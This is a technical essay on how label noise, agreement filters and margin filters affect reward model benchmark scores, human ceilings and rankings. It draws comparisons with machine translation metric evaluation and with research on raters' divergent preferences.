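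The calculation changes if the models differ more on some pairs than on others. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 reward models to predict quality ratings. On the Chat part of RewardBench, which consists mostly of pairs with wide quality gaps, 39 of the 40 scored between 89 and 97%, although their overall scores ranged from 54 to 88%. Clean labels are of little use on pairs that nearly every model gets right. If two models differ mainly on close pairs, a margin filter can reduce the measured difference between them by more than the label noise did.

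Proposals to evaluate only on pairs with high agreement face the same trade-off, and whether they pay depends on where the models differ.

### Errors that raters and models share

The calculations so far assume that label errors are independent of model errors. A more general version of the formula is

observed accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e) + 2c

where c is the share of pairs on which the label and the model are both wrong, minus the share expected by chance. If raters and a model tend to make the same mistakes, c is positive and the model's score is too high.

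Mislabelled pairs can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters mislabel 10 pairs in 100 because they chose the longer response when it was worse. One model shares this bias and makes mistakes only on those 10 pairs, so it scores 100% although its true accuracy is 90%. Another model makes mistakes on five other pairs, so its true accuracy is 95%, but it scores 85% because its correct answers on the 10 mislabelled pairs are also marked wrong. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

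An agreement filter doesn't solve this problem. It keeps a pair when every rater prefers the longer response, even if that response is worse, but may drop the pair if one careful rater notices. The filter removes random errors much more effectively than shared ones, so the errors that remain are more likely to mislead. DeepResearch RewardBench addresses the problem more directly by requiring reports in a group to have similar lengths.

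A preference for longer responses is the obvious candidate for a shared bias. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong correlation between response length and reward. The memory study found something similar in people, even after discarding every slight preference. In a model fitted to the 291 clear preferences, the two strongest predictors of a participant's choice were extra headings and greater length. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in headings multiplied the odds of a choice by about 1.9, and the same increase in relative length multiplied them by about 1.8. Both had more influence than the relevance of the memories to the question. These may be good preferences, since each participant was judging answers to their own questions. But presentation evidently influences even strong preferences, and a margin filter would keep any errors that result.

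Reward models can learn to favor longer responses even when the labels don't. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected labels on up to half of the pairs. With half swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, yet the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu describes the resulting scores as ordered by length, which overstates a correlation of 0.39.

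Wu also argues that rater errors are not random, because they depend on how the question is put. Fifty online raters chose between responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. The page showed only one response, so the raters may have forgotten the other, and the 91% does not measure how often their original choices were wrong. Their agreement with the HH-RLHF labels is a better indication of label quality. They matched those labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is lower than the 63% that Anthropic reported. Neither number shows whether reward models make the same mistakes.

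*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes another departure from the simple formula. Raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so e varies from pair to pair. Models presumably find many of these prompts hard too. That doesn't necessarily favour one model over another, because errors may still be independent among pairs of similar difficulty. But wrong labels hide differences between models most on the pairs where models have the most room to differ.

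### Why results from training don't carry over

Several studies report better results after filtering a reward model's training data. Lin and colleagues kept the training pairs with the largest score gaps, trained new reward models on them, and used these to train policies with PPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. For Llama-2-7B, training the reward model on the top 60% of pairs instead of all of them raised the win rate from 80.1% to 89.8%. Two other models also improved. The best share to keep was between 40 and 60%. Lin and colleagues picked it after trying seven shares, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

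On the unfiltered test set, however, all these reward models had similar accuracy. Only their "calibrated accuracy" rose, which is the average probability that a reward model gives to the labelled choice. A model can raise this number by making its score gaps larger without ranking any pair differently. Since PPO also responds to the size of the gaps, this alone might explain the better policies. The other possible explanation, and the only one that supports filtering a test set, is that the reward models trained on filtered data ranked responses better but noise in the test labels hid the improvement.

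Filtering by a model's score gap also differs from filtering by raters' judgments, and the results depend a good deal on the exact rule. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data on four datasets. They trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and scored the results with another reward model. The best method removed a pair if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label. It gave the highest average reward on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average was 8.48, against 6.32 without cleaning. Removing only the pairs whose labels all six models disagreed with gave an average of 3.27 there. These methods look for wrong labels, so they can keep a correctly labeled pair with a small quality gap. The reward model used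 for scoring may also have shared preferences with the six used for filtering.

The same wrong label also affects training and testing differently. In an accuracy test, every pair counts equally, so reversing any label changes a single model's score by one pair. In training, the usual loss pushes on each pair in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. A correctly labelled pair at 50% therefore gets ten times the push of one at 95%. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins harmed Wu's reward models far more than reversing the 30% with the largest. Bad labels on close pairs are therefore a serious problem in training, and close pairs with good labels may be especially valuable there.

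Random errors in training labels can partly cancel out, because a model learns from thousands of pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the labels in HelpSteer2 with arbitrary ones, which would have made about a quarter of all the labels wrong. The reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. If a quarter of the test labels had been wrong instead, the original model would have scored about 67% by the formula above, without being any worse. Noise in test labels lowers scores more, but it does so predictably for all models as long as the errors are independent.

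Cleaner test labels might have helped in Wu's own experiment. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which he takes as evidence that accuracy is poor at detecting damaged reward models. But he tested on HH-RLHF, and if 24% of its labels are wrong, as the 63% agreement implies, a measured drop of 0.9 points corresponds to a true drop of about 1.8. To find out whether a margin filter improves a test, researchers would need to score the same reward models on filtered and unfiltered test pairs and see which set better recovers differences established in some other way.

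## What filtering does to scores, human ceilings and rankings

Nobody seems to have compared reward models on filtered and unfiltered pairs in this way, but arithmetic can show what to expect. The simplest case is an agreement filter that keeps a pair only if all three raters choose the same response.

### What a unanimity rule keeps

Suppose each rater independently picks the better response with probability p. All three pick it with probability p³, and all three pick the worse one with probability (1 − p)³. So

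share of pairs kept = p³ + (1 − p)³

share of kept pairs with the wrong label = (1 − p)³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The table compares this rule with two ways of labelling every pair, by a single vote and by the majority of three.

| One rater picks the better response | Pairs kept by unanimity | Wrong labels, unanimous pairs | Wrong labels, single vote | Wrong labels, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
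| 90% | 73% | 0.1% | 10% | 3% |
| 80% | 52% | 1.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% | 30% | 22% |
| 60% | 28% | 23% | 40% | 35% |

The rule works well on clear pairs, where raters are right 90% of the time. It keeps 73% of them, and about one in 730 of the kept pairs has the wrong label. On near-ties, where raters are right 60% of the time, it keeps only 28%, and 23% of those are mislabelled. That is better than the 40% error rate of a single vote, but too high for a reliable answer key.

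This happens because unanimity among three raters cubes the odds that the label is right. Odds of 9 to 1 become 729 to 1, but odds of 1.5 to 1 become only about 3.4 to 1. A benchmark builder would need eight unanimous raters to get the error rate on these near-ties below 5%, and fewer than 2% of the near-ties would pass that filter.

The rule also discards 27% of the clear pairs because one rater disagreed with the other two. Those two were right on 90% of these pairs, which is as reliable as a single vote, because the third rater's vote cancels one of theirs.

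### How the better model can lose

Suppose half the pairs in a pool are clear and half are near-ties, with the same 90% and 60% chances as before. Model A ranks 95% of the clear pairs and 55% of the near-ties correctly. Model B is 5 points worse on the clear pairs, at 90%, but 10 points better on the near-ties, at 65%.

| Answer key | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels, all pairs | 75.0% | 77.5% | B by 2.5 points |
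| One vote per pair, all pairs | 68.5% | 67.5% | A by 1.0 |
| Majority of three, all pairs | 72.0% | 71.1% | A by 0.9 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 83.2% | 81.1% | A by 2.1 |

Model A is wrongly ahead even before any filtering. By the noise formula, wrong labels shrink A's lead on clear pairs from 5 points to 4, and B's lead on near-ties from 10 points to 2. With single-vote labels, a near-tie therefore has only a quarter of the weight of a clear pair, although every pair nominally counts the same.

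The unanimity filter then doubles A's false lead. It makes the labels on near-ties somewhat more reliable, so B's measured lead on them grows from 2 points to 5.4. But it also cuts near-ties from 50% of the test to 28%, and A's measured lead on the clear pairs returns to almost its full 5 points.

Most of the damage in this example comes from the votes, however. B is truly the better model overall whenever near-ties make up more than a third of the pool. A test with single votes puts B ahead only if they make up more than 67%, and a test with unanimous pairs only if they make up more than 71%. The filter therefore picks the wrong model in few cases where unfiltered votes would have picked the right one. What it mainly does is make the wrong answer look more certain. If the two models' errors are independent of each other, the filtered test needs about a third as many pairs in the original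 pool to find A significantly better. (It also needs three votes for each, so the number of votes is about the same.)

Keeping every pair and using the majority vote would not put B ahead either, unless the builder hired far more raters. With these numbers, it would take eleven raters per pair.

The filter also raises the same two models' scores by about 14 points compared with single votes. A's true accuracy on the whole pool is 75%, but it scores lower than that on the unfiltered test and higher on the filtered one. Scores of 83% on one benchmark and 70% on another may differ only because their builders used different filtering rules.

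All of this assumes that, within each kind of pair, raters' errors are independent of one another and of the models' errors. The example also treats all near-ties as equally close. In a real pool their gaps vary, and requiring unanimity would keep a larger share of the pairs with wider gaps, so the error rate among the remaining pairs would be somewhat lower than one calculated from the average gap. Filtering can't reverse the models' order in this way if one model is better on both kinds of pair.

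One can also fairly object to calling B the better model, because equal weighting treats a mistake on a near-tie as being as bad as a mistake on a clear pair. If each mistake is instead weighted by the quality gap, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is 2.2 for these clear pairs and 0.4 for the near-ties, A's average penalty is 0.15 per pair and B's is 0.18. By this measure A is the better model and the filtered ranking is correct. A benchmark builder who filters is in effect choosing something close to this weighting, usually without saying so.

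Real models make trade-offs of this kind, though perhaps not such large ones. In Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on pairs of responses from the same model and pairs from two different models. They argue that same-model pairs require finer judgments, because differences in capability make different-model pairs easier. On image generation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on same-model pairs and 79.7% on different-model pairs. The leading judges showed the same pattern on image editing and on responses that mix text and images.

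On image editing, the order of the top two models also depended on the kind of pair. GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 71.7% to 71.0% on single-model pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro led by 79.3% to 76.2% on the others. There were only about 500 pairs of each kind, so GPT-5's 0.7-point lead could easily be chance. But the overall result, 74.9% to 73.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark contains. All these pairs had already passed the filters, so the figures can't show how the models would compare on the half of the pairs that the builders dropped after raters had seen them.

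### A human ceiling made from selected pairs

Benchmark builders like to report human accuracy as a comparison for model scores. Hu and colleagues give accuracies of 66 to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, "compared to >90% for humans". They don't describe testing new people against the answer key, so the human figure probably comes from the agreement between raters on the filtered pairs, which was 95.6% overall and ranged from 95.2 to 96.3% across the three tasks.

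If so, the same votes chose the pairs and then set the ceiling, and high agreement is no surprise.

In the two-model example, two raters agree on 67% of pairs in the full pool. The three original raters agree on every pair that passes the unanimity filter, by construction. But a fourth rater of the same skill, who wasn't involved in the selection, would match the labels on only 80.3% of those pairs. Models A and B score 83.2% and 81.1% on them. Both models are therefore far below human level if it is defined by the original raters' agreement, but slightly above it if it is defined by the fourth rater's.

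About 6.4% of the surviving pairs have the wrong label despite perfect agreement. Nearly all of these mislabeled pairs are near-ties on which three raters happened to make the same mistake. Estimates of label error based on rater agreement are therefore much too low after an agreement filter.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 didn't require unanimity, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but other parts of its procedure raise its human figure of 95.6%. That figure excludes ties, so if two raters preferred A and the third was unsure, the third vote presumably doesn't count as disagreement. The rating company's changes to disputed votes probably raised agreement too.

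If the human figure came from comparing each rater with the majority of three, it would also be inflated, because each rater's own vote helps decide that majority. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would each match the majority 75% of the time, which is about the score of the best model on this benchmark.

The earlier screening by nine model judges lowered the models' scores, since most of the pairs it removed were presumably ones the models got right. Some of the gap between human and model scores on this benchmark therefore comes from how its builders chose the pairs, but measuring how much would require scores on the discarded pairs.

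On the three tasks with human preference votes, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.2%, the best result in the January 2026 version. About a quarter of the time, it chose the response that people had rejected, on pairs where people had mostly agreed. Random label errors probably explain at most a small part of this. A developer can reasonably conclude that the model makes many mistakes that most people would notice. But the figures don't show that an individual person is 20 points more accurate than the model on ordinary pairs, which include ones where people hesitate.

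A human ceiling can be too high because the builder selected the pairs. A fairer one would come from new raters who judge the pairs once and are scored by the same rule as the models. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) does something similar, ranking human evaluators alongside the programs that score translations, using data from several years of a public competition. But careless raters can make the ceiling too low. The paper reports that an earlier study included only one set of human ratings, which did so badly, probably because the annotation was poor, that it was useless as a reference.

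### The 25-point rule in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have dealt with these problems for longer than builders of reward model benchmarks have. They score translations with automatic metrics, which are programs that usually compare a translation with one written by a person. A metric does much the same job as a reward model, and researchers judge it similarly, by whether it ranks translations as people do. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition between metrics.

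WMT's raters score each translation separately on a slider from 0 to 100. A single score is unreliable. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, explain that accurate scores for single sentences would take at least 15 ratings per translation, which would cost too much. WMT instead converts the scores of two translations of the same sentence into a verdict that one is better, a practice it began in 2017. It drops the pair if the scores are within 25 points of each other, because raters might have considered the two equally good. The 25-point threshold comes from the slider's marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

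This is a severe margin filter. Across the 18 language pairs in 2020, it kept 275,897 of 832,868 comparisons, or 33%. The share kept ranged from 17% for English to Chinese to 48% for Tamil to English.

A wide margin between two scores is weaker evidence of a real difference in quality when the scores are unreliable. If random variation gave each rating a standard deviation of 15 points, 24% of pairs of equally good translations would still end up more than 25 points apart, and chance alone would decide which one got the better label. Like the unanimity rule, the 25-point rule drops most of the close pairs but keeps some whose labels are nearly worthless.

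In WMT's results, scores on the surviving pairs depend heavily on a few bad translation systems. WMT scores a metric by subtracting its incorrect verdicts from its correct ones and dividing by the total, so guessing would score 0. Ties count as incorrect. On German to English, the trained metric COMET scored 0.485, meaning it ranked 74% of 16,584 pairs correctly. When Mathur and colleagues left out translations by systems whose overall quality was far from the rest, 6,185 pairs remained and COMET's score fell to 0.090, or 55% correct. COMET must therefore have been right on about 86% of the removed pairs.

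A sentence-level version of BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with the reference translation, fell from a respectable 71% to 49%. Removing the lopsided pairs lowered both metrics' scores and widened COMET's lead over BLEU from under 4 points to nearly 6.

German to English is the most extreme case among the languages translated into English. COMET's score on Chinese to English fell only from 0.171 to 0.142. Wrong labels may also partly explain the low scores, since a metric with a true accuracy of 75% would score 55% if 40% of the remaining labels were wrong. The 25-point rule was supposed to prevent such noise, but we can't tell from these numbers how well it worked.

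By 2021, verdicts derived from slider scores were no longer central, and WMT's *Shared Task* page for that year lists them under the secondary evaluation.

### Close systems and small samples

Metrics are also used to compare whole translation systems. Human judgments are much more reliable here because a system's score averages many ratings, typically 1,500 to 2,500 in 2019. Close comparisons are still a problem, since a new system is usually only a little better than the last one.

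In the 2019 competition, the best metrics correlated with human scores at about 0.9 across all systems. But for 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as the weaker systems were removed, and with only the best four left it approached zero or became negative.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether metrics fail on good systems. They ranked the systems by human score and calculated the correlation between metric and human scores for every four consecutive systems. On German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth and perfectly negatively for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups share three systems. The correlations were similarly unstable at all levels of quality, so the researchers concluded that four systems of similar quality are too few to reveal much about a metric. This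 supports the case for filtering, because poor results on close comparisons can be mostly noise.

But the same study found that easy comparisons had made some metrics look more reliable than they were. On English to German, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.97 and that of ESIM, a trained neural metric, was 0.99, so the two looked about equally good. Without the two outliers among the 22 systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and ESIM's only to 0.93. The correlation of a third metric, YiSi-2, which uses no reference translation, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, because the earlier figure had come from recognising a very bad system. Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation. On Gujarati to English, most metrics scored a bad system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

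Mathur and colleagues then looked at every pair of systems for each language pair, 1,362 comparisons in all, and kept those on which people saw no significant difference. This let them measure how much a gain in BLEU means:

- When BLEU showed no significant difference, people still found one system significantly better in half the cases.
- When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to 3 points, people found no significant difference in more than half.
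- Even when the difference was 3 to 5 points, people found no significant difference in about a quarter.

Most papers published at the time claimed improvements of 1 or 2 points, but a difference of that size corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time. A test limited to comparisons with a clear human winner would have missed this, because it excludes cases where a metric reports a large improvement and people see none.

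Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, went further and tested metrics only on close comparisons, using summaries of news articles. They found that recent papers claimed an average improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, a metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. So they measured how often ROUGE-1 matched human judgments when two systems' scores differed by 0.5 points or less.

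One of the two datasets has 16 summarization systems, which make 120 pairs. ROUGE-1's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.45 on all pairs and 0.08 on the closest 20%. Assuming no ties, this means it ranked about 87 of the 120 pairs correctly, but only 13 of the closest 24. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare word meanings, fell from 0.77 to 0.42, or from about 106 of 120 to 17 of 24. On the other dataset, with 25 systems, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.73 to 0.0.

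This study's close pairs were those with similar metric scores, whereas reward model benchmarks filter by human ratings. Any metric should be less accurate on pairs it scores similarly, and a perfectly calibrated one would be right only about half the time when its scores were nearly equal. The drop therefore shows that a metric can do well on average and still be near random on the comparisons researchers actually make, but it doesn't show that the metrics are defective.

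Even that conclusion is tentative, because 13 correct out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The human rankings were also unstable. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems by human score on two random sets of about 100 articles, the two rankings had a correlation of at most 0.80 to 0.85, which means they ordered at least 8 to 10% of system pairs differently. Deutsch and colleagues therefore called for more and better human judgments, with raters comparing similar systems directly. They also recommended that anyone proposing a new metric report its correlation both overall and at several sizes of score difference.

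## Disagreement that is not rater error

When raters are divided over a pair, people on both sides can be voting carefully, and asking more raters won't produce a single right answer. The calculations so far don't account for this, because they assume that one response in each pair is better and that a dissenting vote is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues studied how common such disagreement is, what causes it, and how reward models handle it.

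### What raters disagree about

The study uses individual votes from MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. MultiPref's raters could call a pair a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the high-disagreement pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

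They call a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of the preferences was significant. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, while divided pairs make up 11% and 15%. A pair on which three raters significantly preferred A and the fourth slightly preferred B is diverging but not divided.

These rates alone don't show that raters have different tastes. If one response is better and each rater independently picks it 90% of the time, four raters will split on 34% of such pairs and three raters on 27%. Requiring a significant preference would lower these figures, but noise could still account for many diverging pairs. MultiPref's rate may also be higher partly because most of its pairs have more raters.

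Reading the pairs gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
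| Unclear task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
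| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 pair, the user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the database server in the first person and the other imitated its command line, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

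Rater errors are a minority of the causes, but the study doesn't prove that the other explanations are right. The three researchers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2), and they were explaining other people's votes after the fact. They also don't report how often the same differences occur in pairs where raters agreed. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a length difference is weak evidence that length caused the disagreement.

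Four votes are also too few to measure how divided opinion is. If people are evenly split on a pair, there is still a 50% chance that four raters will vote three to one. The same problem had already come up in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, collected 100 labels for each item, enough to distinguish an even split from a few stray votes.

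### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model should give similar scores to the two responses in a diverging pair, or at least a smaller gap than on a pair with wide agreement. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One of these models learned to predict HelpSteer2's scores from the raters' combined labels. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.34 on divided ones, so it was almost as decisive when people strongly disagreed. (On agreed ties the gap was 0.86.)

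Training on every vote separately didn't make divided pairs stand out. An even split should pull the score gap towards zero, but the gaps on agreed pairs shrank too, from 1.57 to 0.68 in the same kind of model. This is probably partly because a reward model is given the text but no information about the rater. If most raters in the training data like detail, the model learns to score detailed answers higher, even on pairs where half the raters wanted a short one.

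The study then tested whether the size of the gap could identify divided pairs. It used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random undivided pair. When a small gap was taken as the sign of division, ordinary reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The HelpSteer2 model described above had somewhat smaller gaps on divided pairs than on agreed ones, so it should have scored a little above chance (0.5), but it scored 0.488. The comparison group probably included agreed ties, which have even smaller gaps. If so, the result shows that a small gap can't distinguish a divided pair from one that raters agree is close.

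Language models used as judges behave similarly, picking a winner about as often when raters disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, a judge using the prompt from a popular chatbot benchmark picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 76.0% of pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 65.0%.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response: a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The mean is the average reward and the standard deviation is how much raters differ about it. A rater's preference then depends on a random draw from

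r(A) − r(B), with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

The correlation ρ reflects raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the share of raters who called the pair a tie determines ρ. A draw between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a draw between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and a draw beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. Training adjusts the model so that the predicted share of each verdict matches the raters' votes as closely as possible.

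The next table, calculated from these cut-offs, shows why the spread matters. Both pairs have a mean difference of zero, so an ordinary reward model would treat them the same way.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each side | Significant preference, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 23% |

The top row describes a close pair and the bottom row a divided one. Raters asked only which response is better would split 50–50 on both.

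The new model matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's accuracy (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref, and 68.4% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2) and was better at finding divided pairs, with AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.582 respectively. Another model, which predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate. So raters' disagreement can be partly predicted from the text with little or no loss of accuracy. But an AUROC of 0.615 means the model ranks a divided pair below an undivided one almost 40% of the time, which is too often for it to replace several human votes.

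Plain win-or-lose votes cause a further problem, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out formally. If the model predicts only who wins, then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probability unchanged, so votes alone can't fix the size of either. Graded votes avoid this because the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 set a scale.

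Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low bar and a high bar. The probabilities of clearing the two bars give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and standard deviation of the response's quality. For example, if a response has an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing a bar at 1, the mean and standard deviation both equal 1.

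A model that predicts variance, trained on MultiPref with extra labels from a language model, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary model. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model. The comparison models didn't receive the extra labels, so the RewardBench gain may come from information in those labels rather than from predicting variance. The labels were also derived from a single score per response, which contains no information about how people differ.

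Predicted variance can also guide best-of-n sampling. Fang and colleagues got better results when they penalized responses with high variance, but they measured quality with another reward model that gives a single score, so their results can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served.

### Whether to leave divided items out

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that tests of a language model's general capability should use only items with high agreement, so that they are fair to the model under test. A developer may sensibly decide that a chatbot should refuse requests that some people consider unsafe, or ask for clarification when a request is unclear. A judge that almost always picks a winner will penalize one of two legitimate choices.

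On diverging pairs where one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge picked compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several readings of an unclear prompt and 6.94 for requests for clarification. The 68% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the raters voted. If most of them preferred the complying response, the judge was partly following the majority.

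Zhang and colleagues then used their score-predicting model to search WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades chatbots' answers to real users' prompts. Among the 50 prompts rated most divisive, 21 produced disagreements about whether to comply and 8 were underspecified. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases, and a response asking for clarification lost in five of six. These counts show that the judge is biased on a few dozen prompts, but not how much removing those prompts would change the ranking of chatbots.

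The same facts also support the opposite policy of keeping divided pairs in the benchmark. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred response a 90% chance of being chosen by a rater on every pair, and 90% of raters do choose it on agreed pairs. If evenly divided pairs make up 30% of the full pool, only 78% of all votes match the model's preference, so the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. A test limited to agreed pairs would show perfect calibration. Zhang and colleagues could detect such overconfidence only because their test set included pairs on which raters disagreed.

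These two policies mostly concern different tests. WildBench uses a judge to test chatbots, so it makes sense to leave out items on which the judge is known to be unreliable. A reward model benchmark tests the reward model itself, so dropping pairs on which raters disagree hides the same unreliability that justified dropping them from WildBench. The WildBench recommendation is therefore a poor argument for agreement filters in reward model benchmarks.

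Adding divided pairs to an ordinary accuracy test would do little to detect overconfidence. Either answer on an evenly divided pair matches half the votes, so these pairs pull every model's accuracy towards 50%. To detect overconfidence, a benchmark must compare the model's probabilities with the raters' vote shares and report the result separately from accuracy. Chatbot developers who use only items that raters agree on also can't see how a chatbot handles contested requests. They can test that separately, against whatever policy they have chosen.

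### Votes without a stable preference behind them

Both policies assume that a vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this often isn't true. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently when asked again. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In both cases, a split vote would reflect neither a mistake about which response is better nor a lasting difference in taste.

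The evidence comes from ratings of single items on scales of about 100 points, not from pairwise votes. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. Because these cases were chosen for their inconsistency, the 25 (57%) can't be used to estimate how many ratings overall reflect no real preference. The researchers also used the content to tell the two groups apart, so it is unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into the first group.

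In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes the combined verdict too permissive. But a rater who marks almost everything as very harmful will automatically look consistent, so the rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings.

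The paper accepts that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, so its criticism applies most to close pairs and questions of value. It also suggests asking the same people again, which the study of diverging preferences did not do. Raters who truly disagree about a pair should repeat their opposing votes, while raters with no real preference should often switch. An agreement filter removes both kinds of pair without distinguishing them. Retesting would still miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else, because that rater's answers would be consistent.

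People sometimes find more than one response acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to locally relevant prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people rated each response as acceptable or not. At least two responses won majority approval on 85 of 107 prompts (79%). The paper argues that picking a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural viewpoints, such as 1957 and 1963 as dates for the country's independence.

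The 79% figure is weak evidence for this cultural explanation. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses. The result does show that a forced choice can turn two acceptable answers into a winner and a loser. Such a pair may be close rather than divided, because the same person can be happy with either response.

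### Testing one person's preferences

A benchmark can also resolve disagreement by specifying whose preference counts. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs, each for a different user with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote the chosen response to meet the list and the rejected one to avoid meeting it. Human checkers rated how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving the chosen ones about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

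This makes the preferences personal but the gaps between chosen and rejected responses wide. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so a model can get some pairs right without knowing anything about the user. The standard test withholds the user's history, and the best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash. With the user's list, the same model scored 97.8% to 99.1%, so the labels are clear once the judge knows what the user wants.

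The list raised the model's accuracy by 23 to 25 points in each area. This difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to a failure to personalize, because a model without the user's history can't predict preferences that the question doesn't reveal. Ma and colleagues found that adding the history directly lowered the accuracy of general reward models, which had not learned to use it. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level.

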